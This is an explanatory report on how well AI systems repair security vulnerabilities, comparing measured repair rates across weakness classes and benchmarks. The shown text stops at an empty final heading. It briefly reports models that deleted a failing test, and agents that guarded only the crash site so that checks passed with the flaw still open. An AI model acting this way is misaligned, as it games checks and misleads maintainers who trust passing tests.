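# How reliable AI-generated security patches are across vulnerability classes

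## What a security patch is and how an AI system writes one

A security patch is a change to a program's code that removes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone read data they should not see, alter it, or stop the program from working. Most patches are small. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2018) examined more than 4,000 fixes across 682 open-source projects and found a median of seven changed lines, compared with 16 for bug fixes in general. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites 40,009 newly published vulnerabilities for 2024, 38% more than the year before. People now use language models for this kind of work, which requires many short pieces of code. The models produce many fixes that work and many that only appear to, and how often a fix works depends in part on the type of vulnerability.

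### Flaws, and how they come to light

Suppose a picture viewer written in the programming language C opens files that may include a caption of up to 63 characters. Wherever the viewer displays a caption, it first copies the text into a 64-byte space in memory, which has room for 63 one-byte characters and the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C. The viewer doesn't check the caption's length before copying it. If a file has a 500-character caption, the viewer writes the excess over whatever is stored next in memory. The program may crash, or an attacker who has carefully chosen the excess text may take control of it.

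Programmers make this mistake often enough for it to have a name, out-of-bounds write. It is CWE-787 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness classes described in MITRE's *About CWE*. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* (2025) gives two more examples from web software: CWE-89, SQL injection, where a database runs a user's text as part of a command, and CWE-79, cross-site scripting, where a web page delivers one visitor's input to another visitor's browser as working code. A separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), covers individual vulnerabilities in particular products. It lets two parties be sure they mean the same vulnerability, according to *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. If the viewer were a real product, its caption flaw could have its own CVE identifier, and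 it would share the label CWE-787 with many other CVE entries.

People find many memory flaws by fuzzing, which means running the program on automatically generated inputs until it fails. An out-of-bounds write often does no visible damage at first, so they usually fuzz a test build that contains a sanitizer. AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, checks before each memory access that the address belongs to a valid object. On a bad access, it prints a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to it. The input that caused the bad access, here the file with the 500-character caption, is called a proof of concept (PoC).

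A stack trace shows where the program failed, which may not be where the mistake is. Suppose one function in the viewer reads the caption from the file, and two others later copy it, one to draw a thumbnail and one to print the page. The PoC crashes the thumbnail function, but the root cause is in the reading function, which let an overlong caption in. The reading function had finished by the time of the crash, so it does not appear in the trace. In real programs, the crash can be even further from the root cause. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, an implementation of the language Ruby, where the crash occurs in the component that runs programs but the root cause is in the compiler. An AI system's patch guarded only the crash site.

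A symptom guard is a patch that blocks the reported failure but leaves the root cause in place. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) sorts these patches by mechanism. Some put a check directly before the failing operation. Others clamp the bad value or replace it with a dummy value. Some repair one path from the root cause but leave another open, and others add a check that can never trigger.

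### What a correct patch has to do

*SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 79 papers on automated vulnerability repair, requires a patch to fix the vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve the program's original functionality. Fixing the vulnerability means closing it for every input that can reach the root cause, not just for the proof of concept (PoC). When a patch breaks something that used to work, this is called a regression.

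Meeting one condition is no guarantee of the others. All four of these patches to the picture viewer stop the crash on the PoC:

| Patch | Closes the whole flaw? | Adds no new flaw? | Preserves legitimate behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thumbnail function skips captions over 63 characters | No: printing the same file still overflows | Yes | Yes |
| The reading function refuses files with captions over 31 characters | Yes | Yes | No: valid files with captions of 32 to 63 characters no longer open |
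| The reading function cuts captions to 64 characters | Yes | No: the text fills all 64 bytes, the end marker has no room, and the viewer reads on into neighbouring memory | Yes |
| The reading function refuses files with captions over 63 characters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last would make a reasonable upstream fix, meaning the patch that the software's maintainers adopt. Researchers often judge a model's patch against the upstream fix, but maintainers' fixes can also be flawed. Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete and about 5% cause regressions. They extrapolated from 50 vulnerabilities they checked by hand. The true shares are probably higher, because they could count only follow-up fixes that the project's records linked to the original. The median time to correct an incomplete fix was half a year.

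The same failures turn up in patches from recent models, and more often. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted 6,080 patches from two models by roughly these conditions. Only 26.0% met all of them. Another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. The test was hard because the company picked six newly disclosed vulnerabilities whose fixes span several places in the code, and some of the prompts contained wrong guidance.

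In a more ordinary setting, *ContraFix* (2026), which presents a repair system of the same name, reports that 77 of the system's patches passed a benchmark's own validation but were wrong on manual inspection. Of these, 44 were incomplete and 33 broke legitimate behaviour. One of the 33 rejected any input whose three fields were not on the same line. The format allows them to be spread over several lines, so this patch made the same kind of mistake as the 31-character limit, but in a real program.

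### The stages of repair

Automated repair follows the steps a human programmer would take: locate the flaw, write the change, build the program, test it, and have someone review the result.

Locating means using a bug report or stack trace to find the code that needs changing. Some studies skip this stage and give the model the vulnerable function. Wei and colleagues call this patch generation with a "location oracle", as opposed to end-to-end generation. Success rates with a location oracle are a poor guide to end-to-end success rates. Locating the code can be difficult even with a stack trace. At Google, Nowakowski and Keller (2024, *AI-powered patching*) started by choosing the first file in the trace that shared a directory with the failing test. They then asked the language model to choose the file, which worked less well than they had hoped. Finally, they trained a small separate model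 on thousands of past bugs to score each file.

To write a patch, the model receives the code and the error report and returns either a rewritten function or a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add. Ordinary software then applies the change to the code. Building the program catches patches that do not compile, and many systems send the compiler's error message back to the model for another try.

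Testing a patch involves a security check and a behaviour check. The security check tests whether anything can still trigger the vulnerability, most simply by rerunning the PoC on the sanitizer build. The behaviour check runs the patched program on legitimate inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. It usually uses the project's existing tests, and sometimes also a developer's test, which the maintainers added with the upstream fix to specify correct behaviour. Either check can miss a faulty patch if it tests too little. For example, the thumbnail patch in the table passes a security check that only reruns the PoC, and the 31-character patch passes any behaviour check whose sample files all have short captions.

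Nowakowski and Keller kept human reviewers even for patches that had passed every automated test, because the models sometimes suggested bad fixes. One removed the failing test instead of fixing the problem. Another dealt with a data race, a clash between parts of a program running at the same time, by making the parts run one after the other, with a comment that they could not run in parallel. In a first round of review, reviewers rejected roughly 10 to 20% of the generated changes. The owners of the code then accepted about 95% of the rest without discussion, a higher rate than for changes written by people. That rate is not a measure of correctness. The first reviewers had already removed bad suggestions, and Nowakowski and Keller say the owners may have trusted the patches more because a machine had produced them.

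### From templates to agents

Automated repair is older than language models. Template methods apply a ready-made correction wherever they recognise a pattern, such as replacing an unsafe copying function with a safer one. Li and colleagues find them effective for small fixes with an obvious cause, but rigid otherwise. AutoPaG, an early tool for out-of-bounds flaws, worked only when the flaw and its fix were in the same function. Search methods try many edits. GenProg, the best known of them, recombined pieces of the program's existing code until a version passed all the tests, but a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2021) notes that, of 55 bugs GenProg had apparently fixed, stricter testing confirmed correct patches for two.

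Pearce and colleagues were the first to try general-purpose language models on security fixes "zero-shot", meaning with no training for the task. The models of the time only continued a text, so the researchers removed the flawed code or turned it into a comment, in most cases added a note that a bug had been there, and had the model continue the file. On small programs that the researchers had generated or written by hand, the models together repaired every scenario, but it took many attempts. On the generated programs, 3,688 of 58,500 suggestions worked.

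The researchers then tested the models on 12 real vulnerabilities in three C libraries, telling them where the upstream fix had been made. For eight of the 12, at least one patch passed both the PoC and the project's tests. ExtractFix, an older tool that derives a logical condition from the crash, succeeded on ten. The count of eight overstates the models' success. The researchers read 38 of the passing patches, those in which the models had the highest confidence, and judged 24 of them unreasonable. For two of the eight vulnerabilities, they found no reasonable patch. These models are long obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest.

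The same is true of the figure from Google's 2024 report. Nowakowski and Keller ran their pipeline on bugs in Google's own C/C++, Java and Go code. Their first models fixed around 5%. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, with extra training on several thousand earlier fixes, reached 15%. It did best on uninitialised values, where a program uses a variable before storing anything in it. The 15% refers to bugs that sanitizers caught during unit tests, which are short tests of single parts of a program. Later accounts, including Meta's, treat it as a rate for crashes found by fuzzing.

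In both studies, a fixed procedure chose the code that went into the prompt, and the model could not look at any other code. A retry loop improves on a single prompt but keeps that limit. Meta built one in 2025 as a baseline for its benchmark AutoPatchBench. A script collects the functions on the stack trace, prompts the model to rewrite one of them, compiles the result, reruns the PoC, and returns any error to the model. With one of the models, 44 of the 73 patches that stopped the crash came on the first attempt, and the rest took more rounds. But more rounds would not help such a system find the root cause in the picture viewer, because the reading function is not on the stack trace.

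A patching agent is a language model with tools to search and read the whole code base, edit files, build the program and run tests. The model chooses each step based on the last result. An agent could trace the caption from the thumbnail function back to where it entered the program. But nothing requires it to, and an agent wrote the mruby patch that guarded only the crash site.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed workflow, a single agent, a team of agents with separate roles, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Each was tested on 19 Java vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated defence systems. A patch counted as a success if it stopped the crash and passed the project's functional tests. Claude Code succeeded on 16, and the best purpose-built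 system succeeded on 13 using much less computation. The sample is small, and every system also received the code change that had introduced the flaw, which greatly narrows down where to look.

Agents have since moved into routine use. Google DeepMind's *Using advanced AI to fix critical software vulnerabilities* (2025) introduced the agent CodeMender, which Google now uses to propose patches to open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests. During the beta, a Google engineer also reads each patch before the maintainers do.

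## Measured repair rates by weakness class

For most weakness classes, nobody has measured well how often AI systems fix flaws correctly. Few studies report results by class, and those that do use different models, programming languages and ways of checking patches. Most of the classes they report also contain only a handful of flaws.

### Six classes of Java flaws

The most detailed figures come from a small study of Java code. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reproduced 64 of the 79 flaws in Vul4J, a public collection. One of Google's Gemini Flash models then wrote five patches for each reproduced flaw. A timeout eliminated one patch, leaving 319.

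Al-Maamari names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction but as Gemini 3.0 Flash in the description of the set-up. The newer model is more likely, because the set-up cites Google's page for Gemini 3 Flash.

The prompt contained the vulnerable code and the name of its weakness class, and asked for a corrected version that preserved all functionality. The model could not search the project, run anything or see test results. Al-Maamari then applied three checks to each patch. The first was whether the project compiled. The second was a security check, which ran a PoC test and also scanned the code for suspicious patterns with a tool called Semgrep. The third was a behaviour check with the project's full test suite. About a quarter of the patches passed all three:

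| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three checks | 79 | 24.8% |
| Compiled, but left the flaw open and failed the test suite | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Passed the test suite, but left the flaw open | 33 | 10.3% |
| Closed the flaw, but failed the test suite | 1 | 0.3% |

Al-Maamari's label for the 164 patches, "Insecure & Breaking", overstates the breakage, because one failed test is enough to qualify. The median patch in the study passed 99.9% as many tests as the human fix. The main problem with these 164 patches was that they didn't fix the security flaw. The 33 patches in the fourth row are more dangerous in practice, because a project that runs only its ordinary tests would accept them.

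Al-Maamari gives separate rates for the six classes with at least 20 patches. The number of flaws in each class follows from the five patches per flaw:

| Weakness class | Flaws | Patches | Compiled | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop (CWE-835) | 8 | 40 | 100% | 45% |
| XML external entities (CWE-611) | 5 | 25 | 80% | 40% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 5 | 25 | 72% | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 6 | 30 | 83% | 17% |
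| Permissions (CWE-264) | 4 | 20 | 100% | 15% |
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 8 | 40 | 95% | 0% |

An XML external entity flaw lets an XML document make the program fetch other files or addresses. A path traversal flaw lets a user supply a file name that leads outside the folder they are meant to stay in.

Compilation rate is evidently a poor guide to whether a patch works. All 20 permissions patches compiled, but seven (35%) passed the whole test suite with the flaw still open, compared with 10.3% of patches across all classes.

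The other 28 flaws fall into 15 classes, with fewer than two flaws per class on average. By subtraction, 38 of the 139 patches for these flaws worked (27%), compared with 41 of 180 (23%) for the six classes in the table.

### What eight flaws can show

The zero repair rate for input validation is weaker evidence than 40 independent failures would be, because the 40 attempts covered only eight flaws, with five attempts at each. Attempts at the same flaw are not independent, since the same model reads the same code each time and may well misunderstand it in the same way.

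A short calculation shows how much this matters. If a model's true success rate for a class is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a run of failures is the one that makes this chance 5%. (Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound.)

- With 40 independent attempts, (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p* is about 7%.
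- With eight independent attempts, (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* is about 31%.

If the five attempts at a flaw always succeed or fail together, the study has only eight trials for this class, and the true rate could be as high as 31%. The right bound lies between 31% and the bound for 40 independent attempts, depending on how alike the attempts were. For a maintainer with a new flaw, 31% is the safer bound to assume. If the true rate is that high, input validation flaws could be easier to repair than path traversal flaws appear to be in the same table.

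The other rates are also fragile. Five of the 30 cross-site scripting patches worked, and all five could be for a single flaw. The same is true of the five successes for path traversal and the three for permissions. Al-Maamari doesn't report how the successes were distributed across flaws.

The infinite-loop result is somewhat firmer, because with five attempts per flaw, 18 successes must cover at least four of the eight flaws. But fixing four of eight flaws is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. If the model had fixed four infinite-loop flaws and no input-validation flaws, and the two classes were equally hard, all four fixed flaws would fall in the same class by chance about 8% of the time. The table therefore gives some reason to think that infinite loops are easier to fix than input-validation flaws, but almost no reason to rank the four classes in between.

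### PatchEval and VulnRepairEval

Wei and colleagues' PatchEval benchmark is larger, but it reports results by programming language and patch size, not by weakness class. Of its 1,000 vulnerabilities, 230 have an environment for running the patched program: 83 in Go, 77 in JavaScript and 70 in Python. These 230 cover 39 weakness classes. A patch must stop the PoC and pass the project's unit tests where suitable ones exist. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 176 of the 230 have both kinds of test, so the other 54 have only a security check.

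In 2025, Wei and colleagues gave ten models and three agents one attempt at each of the 230 vulnerabilities and told them which function was at fault. The best system, SWE-Agent running on Gemini 2.5, fixed 53, or 23%. Between them, the 13 systems fixed 98 vulnerabilities, but only five were fixed by all 13.

Even without class labels, these overlaps show that some vulnerabilities were hard for all the models of that time, whoever made them. The systems fixed 43 vulnerabilities each on average. If their successes had been spread at random, together they would have fixed about 214 of the 230, but they left 132 unfixed. Another 15 were each fixed by only one system, so one model's record is an unreliable guide to what another model can fix.

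*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 23 Python CVEs and published the result for each CVE, so repairs can be counted by weakness class. Each model received the vulnerable files but was not told what was wrong. A patch counted as a success if the original proof-of-concept exploit stopped working, and the benchmark did not check whether the program still behaved correctly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed five of the 23, and the 12 models together fixed eight.

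Gemini fixed all three flaws in which a program loads a YAML configuration file in a way that lets the file run code. Its other two successes were among the five flaws that let an attacker inject commands or code. No model fixed either of the two cross-site scripting flaws, either of the two path traversal flaws, or any of the three slow regular expressions, which are text-search patterns that take extremely long on certain inputs.

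Those zeros mainly reflect failures to find flaws. The six models that Wang and colleagues examined most closely almost never identified the regular expression or cross-site scripting flaws. In one case, DeepSeek R1 noticed that a regular expression could run for a long time, but it judged the risk minimal and wrote no patch. These figures are of little use to a maintainer who already has a bug report, since the report identifies the flaw.

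Wang and colleagues also ran several models inside SWE-Agent, where DeepSeek V3 did best, with six of 23 counted as repaired. It tended to filter the input instead of changing the program's logic. This blocked the PoC, but Wang and colleagues note that it may not have addressed the root cause. Some of the six repairs may therefore treat only the symptom.

### Results for 2026 models

The overall rates from 2025 are now badly out of date. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, ran PatchEval again with newer models. Their own multi-agent system, EviRepair, passed the benchmark's tests on 89.1% of the 230 vulnerabilities when it used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Most of the improvement on 2025 can't be due to their design, because OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, reached 87.8% with the same model. The agents received a description of each vulnerability but had to find the code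 themselves. (Newer models may also have seen more of the public fixes in training.)

Test conditions still affect pass rates so much that a class rate is hard to use without knowing them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed on 78.3% of the vulnerabilities in this study. Tran and colleagues ran the same combination on 169 of the PatchEval vulnerabilities, and it passed on 43.8%. They told the agent where the vulnerable code was, but not the vulnerability's description or weakness class. The two sets of vulnerabilities are not identical, but that can't explain much of the gap.

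Shi and colleagues also compared the systems by weakness class, averaging each system's results over three models. EviRepair works out what a patch must block and what it must leave alone before writing it. On PatchEval, its largest gains over the ordinary agents were on authorization flaws, where a program lets people do things they have no right to do. The next largest were on flaws in which a user controls a file path, followed by open redirects, in which a link to a trusted site sends the visitor to another site. All the systems did about equally well on code injection and SQL injection.

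EviRepair's gain on authorization flaws doesn't give the repair rate for that class, but a large gain is possible only where the ordinary agents left many flaws unfixed, so authorization was probably one of their weaker classes. EviRepair had no advantage on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests the attacker chooses. Shi and colleagues suspect that their own set-up explains this result, because the agents had no network access and could not observe such requests.

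The ranking of languages by repair rate varies between systems, so a ranking of weakness classes may vary too. In the 2025 test, SWE-Agent fixed 34% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities, 23% of those in Go and 11% of those in Python. In 2026, EviRepair with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the reverse order, passing on 94% in Python, 92% in Go and 82% in JavaScript. *ContraFix* also reports its lowest rate for JavaScript, 63%, against 77% for Python and 81% for Go. Shi and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent and model, of which six did best on Python and three on JavaScript. All these systems ran on the same 230 vulnerabilities, except ContraFix, which ran on 225 of them.

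### Memory flaws

The samples are larger for memory flaws in C and C++. SEC-bench is a benchmark of 300 such vulnerabilities, 200 from the CVE list and 100 from Google's OSS-Fuzz. *AgenticRepair* (2026) presents a repair system that used GPT-5.2 and produced passing patches for 220 of them. To pass, a patch had to compile, and the patched program had to run on the proof-of-concept input without a sanitizer error and finish normally. No separate test covered legitimate inputs.

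| Weakness class | Flaws | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 150 | 74.7% |
| Null pointer dereference | 52 | 73.1% |
| Use-after-free | 51 | 68.6% |

A null pointer dereference occurs when a program tries to use an object that isn't there, and a use-after-free occurs when it uses memory it has already released. The differences between the classes are too small to distinguish from chance, because with 51 flaws, chance can shift a rate by about 13 points in either direction.

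Most of the failures were also unrelated to the type of flaw. In 53 of the 80 failed cases, the system produced a malformed diff that could not be applied to the code. Only 25 patches compiled but still failed the PoC run. A simple format check and a retry might have fixed many of the 53 diffs, so the table probably understates GPT-5.2's ability to repair these flaws.

Shi and colleagues found a clearer pattern on the same benchmark. All the systems they tested did well on heap buffer overflows, a common kind of out-of-bounds access. EviRepair's gains were largest on use-after-free and null pointer flaws, where the crash is often far from the root cause. These results match the order in the table but don't independently confirm it, because both studies used the same 300 vulnerabilities.

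It is unclear whether memory flaws as a group are easier to repair than the mostly web-related flaws in PatchEval. ContraFix passed on 92.0% of SEC-bench and 73.8% of PatchEval, and EviRepair with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed on 96.3% and 89.1%. But Codex did worse on SEC-bench than on PatchEval with each of the three models that Shi and colleagues tried. The comparison also favours SEC-bench, which gives the agent a sanitizer report and has the weaker behaviour check.

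### Where the studies agree and conflict

Two further studies give class results that are hard to reconcile with Al-Maamari's. *RAVEN* (2026) describes a system that repaired 72 of 83 real vulnerabilities from ten classes. *RegoMender* (2026) covers 132 real vulnerabilities in Rego, a language for writing rules about who may access what. A single prompt repaired 26.6% of these, a general repair agent 67.6%, and the RegoMender system 86.4%.

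For the classes that appear in more than one study, or that have a well-known standard fix, the reported rates are:

| Weakness class | Al-Maamari | Wang and colleagues, best model | *RAVEN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML external entities | 40% | – | – |
| Unsafe YAML loading | – | 3 of 3 | – |
| SQL injection | – | – | 87% |
| Code or command injection | – | 2 of 5 | 67% |
| Cross-site scripting | 17% | 0 of 2 | 87% |
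| Path traversal | 20% | 0 of 2 | – |
| Permissions and other access control | 15% | – | 75–100% |

The studies disagree most on cross-site scripting, where Al-Maamari reports a repair rate of 17% and RAVEN reports 87%. This is partly because RAVEN counts partial fixes as successes, while Al-Maamari's PoC test could reject them. RAVEN is also a multi-step system that looks up relevant material, while Al-Maamari used a single prompt. Neither study shows how much each difference contributes, so neither figure establishes a general repair rate for cross-site scripting.

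Access control shows a similar gap, but the other studies suggest that the low repair rates are due more to simple methods than to the class itself. Al-Maamari's single prompt fixed 15% of permissions flaws, and a single prompt also did poorly in RegoMender's test. Systems that take more steps did much better. RegoMender beat the general repair agent by 20.0 percentage points on incorrect authorization and by 19.3 on privilege management, and EviRepair's largest PatchEval gains were also on authorization. RAVEN repaired every case of missing authorization, where the program has no permission check.

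Tran and colleagues describe a failed repair of Synapse, a chat server that revealed the names of private rooms to people who had not joined them. Three agents each wrote a patch. One correctly checked whether the person had joined the room. The other two checked whether the person belonged to the wider group that listed the room, so group members could still see private rooms they had never joined. The program that combined the three proposals chose the wrong rule and discarded the correct patch.

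The studies agree most on flaws that have a standard fix. Unsafe YAML loading can usually be fixed just by replacing the risky function with a safer one, and XML external entity flaws can often be fixed by turning off a feature. Both had high repair rates compared with other classes in the same study. Shi and colleagues attribute the similar results on SQL injection and code injection to fixes that follow well-known patterns.

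Some flaws are hard to fix even when their class has a standard remedy. Tran and colleagues describe an SQL injection flaw in Django, a framework for building websites, where the same check was missing from two routes through one function. Three agents each added a useful protection, but all three patches failed because none covered the shorter route, which the proof-of-concept exploit used. A later step compared the agents' notes, which revealed the gap and led to a working patch.

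### Classes with few measured flaws

Tran and colleagues sort their 169 PatchEval vulnerabilities by class. Path traversal is the largest, with 27, followed by code injection with 26. SQL injection has 11 and missing authorization has 10. Another 27 classes have fewer than ten each, and cross-site scripting doesn't reach ten either.

The samples are smaller than these counts suggest because one vulnerability can have several labels. The 169 vulnerabilities have 276 labels in total. Unnecessary privileges, improper privilege management and improper authorization each have six cases in Python, two in JavaScript and four in Go, so these are very likely the same 12 vulnerabilities counted three times. If so, a system that does well on them will appear strong in three classes.

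*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 Python vulnerabilities from 60 weakness classes. The largest classes have eight cases each, and 42 classes have only one. The best agent, OpenHands running on the older model Claude Sonnet 4, produced 41 patches that passed a security check, a behaviour check and manual review. The study measures the overall rate carefully, but its result for each of the 42 single-case classes is only one success or one failure.

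Samples of memory flaws outside SEC-bench are small too. Tran and colleagues also tested their system on 35 C and C++ vulnerabilities from the VulnLoc+ benchmark, of which 23 were buffer overflows and only two were use-after-free flaws. Wang and colleagues' counts by class include only one mistake in cryptographic logic, which no model fixed.

A study needs about 96 separate flaws in a class to measure a repair rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way. Repeated attempts at the same flaws don't make up for having too few. Among the classes with published rates here, only out-of-bounds access on SEC-bench, with 150 flaws, is large enough.

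## Why some weakness classes are harder to repair

Researchers have proposed six possible causes for the differences between weakness classes: how far the failure is from its root cause, whether the fix follows a standard pattern, how large the change is, whether the flaw produces an automatic failure signal, which programming language the code is written in, and how common similar fixes are in the models' training data. Several of these usually vary together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

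### Distance from the crash to the root cause

The mruby flaw, CVE-2022-1276, shows how an agent can stop a crash without fixing its cause. Shen and colleagues trace it through these steps:

1. The mruby compiler translates a Ruby program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, which a separate component called the virtual machine then runs.
2. If a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own storage slot. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them all into one array and puts the array in a single slot.
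3. One kind of assignment takes up two extra slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. The check that decides whether to pack uses 14 instead.
4. An assignment with 13 ordinary arguments therefore has 15 in total, but the compiler leaves them unpacked.
5. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and treats the value in the first slot as an array. The value is not an array, so the virtual machine reads memory it shouldn't, and the sanitizer reports an out-of-bounds read.

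The stack trace shows only the virtual machine because the compiler has already finished. The upstream fix corrects the packing check in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value is an array before unpacking it.

The patch stops the crash on the proof of concept but leaves two problems. First, other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way, and a similar assignment to an array still causes an out-of-bounds read. Second, if the first argument is a real array, it passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list. The program then computes a wrong result without crashing.

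Shen and colleagues examined where agents made their edits when patching SEC-bench's 300 flaws. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, edited a function on the crash stack in 81% of its patches. This is often the right place, but for 92 of the flaws the upstream fix lies elsewhere, and 64% of Codex's patches for those still edited a function on the stack. If Codex wrote one patch per flaw, the two figures imply a rate of about 88% for the other 208, so it was somewhat less likely to edit the crash stack when the root cause lay elsewhere.

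A flaw can have more than one good fix, so the 64% is not the share of patches that were wrong. Stronger evidence comes from PatchBench, where every root cause lies outside the crash stack. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed stricter checks, 41 were incomplete guards near the crash. The same was true of 47 of the 87 such patches from Claude Code.

The distance between the crash and the root cause explains failures within the memory classes better than differences between them. That distance is often large in use-after-free and null pointer flaws, but *AgenticRepair*'s pass rates for these classes were close to its rate for out-of-bounds access. Its security check may have hidden a real difference, because it only reran the PoC, and a patch like the one for mruby would have passed.

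### Standard fixes and application rules

Al-Maamari attributes the differences in repair rates in the Java study to how much a fix depends on the application. Infinite loops are at the "mechanical" end of Al-Maamari's scale, because the fix only has to make the loop stop at the right point. Input validation is at the "semantic" end, because a fix depends on what counts as valid input in that application. The repair rates, 45% for infinite loops and 0% for input validation, fit this account but can't confirm it, because Al-Maamari derived the scale from them.

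The patch failures suggest that the model could write valid Java but often misjudged what had to change. Of the 164 patches that compiled but failed both the security check and the test suite, Al-Maamari classifies 143 as using the wrong repair strategy and changing the program's behaviour. Another 17 misused a programming interface, and four removed too much functionality.

Access control allows a better test. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes each application as having an intended policy that allows or denies each possible request. The application is vulnerable if its code allows a request that the policy denies. A correct patch must deny every request that exploits the reported flaw and still allow every legitimate request that the code allowed before.

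Some weaknesses are harder to repair because programmers rarely write down the security property a patch must enforce. An out-of-bounds write is a mistake in any program, but whether one user may read another's record depends on the application.

Liu and colleagues collected 46 access-control flaws from six web applications and wrote a security check and a behaviour check for each. Eight models answered a single prompt that contained the files changed by the upstream fix, and repaired 37.7% of the flaws on average. Claude Code and Codex, which could read the whole code base, averaged 77.9%. With the same underlying model, Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 30.4% for the single prompt and 79.0% for Claude Code. (Claude Code's own rate varied between 71.7% and 84.8% over three runs, so small differences in this study mean little.)

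Factors other than application rules explain part of this gap. In the single-prompt test, 37.5% of the patches were malformed diffs that could not be applied. When the researchers returned the error message and let the models try again, the average repair rate rose to 51.2%. It rose to 66.0% when the models could also request any file in the code base, even though they no longer received the upstream fix's files as a hint about where to look.

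This suggests that the code often contains the rule, but outside the files that need fixing. If so, access control flaws will be easier to repair for an agent that reads widely than for a model that sees little code. Some of the remaining failures may occur because the rule was never written into the code, so no agent could find it.

### Size and spread of the change

Flaws with larger upstream fixes are harder for models to repair, but the relationship is weak in the Java study. Al-Maamari compared the size of the human fix for each of the 64 flaws with the average score of the model's five patches. The score gave equal weight to closing the flaw and to the share of tests passed.

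Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree exactly, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. For patch size it was −0.331, and a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Squaring it gives 0.11, so patch size accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the ranking. The length of the vulnerable code and the number of separate paths through it made no measurable difference.

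Wei and colleagues found a steep decline on PatchEval. These are average repair rates for their 13 systems when told which function was at fault:

| Lines changed by the upstream fix | Flaws | Average repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 59 | 32.5% |
| 5–10 | 44 | 23.6% |
| 10–20 | 62 | 13.4% |
| 20–50 | 46 | 10.0% |
| More than 50 | 19 | 2.1% |

Repair rates also fell when the upstream fix was spread across more of the code. The systems repaired 25.3% of flaws on average when the fix changed one block of code, but 5.0% when it changed more than three. None repaired any of the seven flaws whose fix involved more than two files.

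All these systems used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models handle large fixes much better. Of the 230 flaws, 65 had upstream fixes of more than 20 lines, and the 2025 systems averaged a 7.7% pass rate on those. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 test, the coding agent OpenCode failed on 28 of the same 230 flaws. It therefore passed on at least 37 of the 65 (57%), even if all 28 of its failures were among them.

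The size of a fix is also hard to separate from the kind of flaw. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers flaws in software that acts on a language model's output. Existing repair methods fixed 25.8% of them on average, 10.8% below the figure for other flaws in language-model software and 15.5% below that for conventional software. The upstream fixes were larger, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the other flaws in language-model software. But all the changes were in code that handles the boundary between the language model and the rest of the program. The methods may have struggled with the amount of code, this unfamiliar kind of boundary, or both.

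Small fixes can also be hard. The upstream fix for mruby corrected only one condition, but that condition was in a component that didn't appear in the stack trace.

### Failure signals

A sanitizer works on any C program, so an agent can rerun the PoC and see whether the memory error is gone. Most web flaws have no such tool, so someone has to write a test for each one. For example, an application that shows one patient's record to another patient does not crash or print an error. To detect this, Liu and colleagues put a unique random string in the victim's data and checked whether it appeared in the response to the attacker. For unauthorised changes, they inspected the database.

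In *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, Wang and Meng measured how much a substitute signal helps. Their system, SlicePatch, repairs PHP web applications. It runs the original and patched applications side by side, sends the same attacks and harmless requests to each, and reports any problems to the model. Using GPT-5, SlicePatch repaired 91 of 96 flaws with this comparison and 80 without it.

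But a missing signal can't be the main reason repair rates differed between classes in Al-Maamari's study. The model could not run anything, so it had no signal for any class, yet the rates ranged from 0% to 45%. A class can also have a high repair rate without a signal. Claude Code and Codex repaired more than three-quarters of the access-control flaws with only a written description of each attack and no PoC to run.

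A signal can also mislead. In mruby, the sanitizer error pointed to the virtual machine and disappeared once the agent added a guard at the crash site. An agent that takes this as proof of success has no reason to look at the compiler.

### Language and build system

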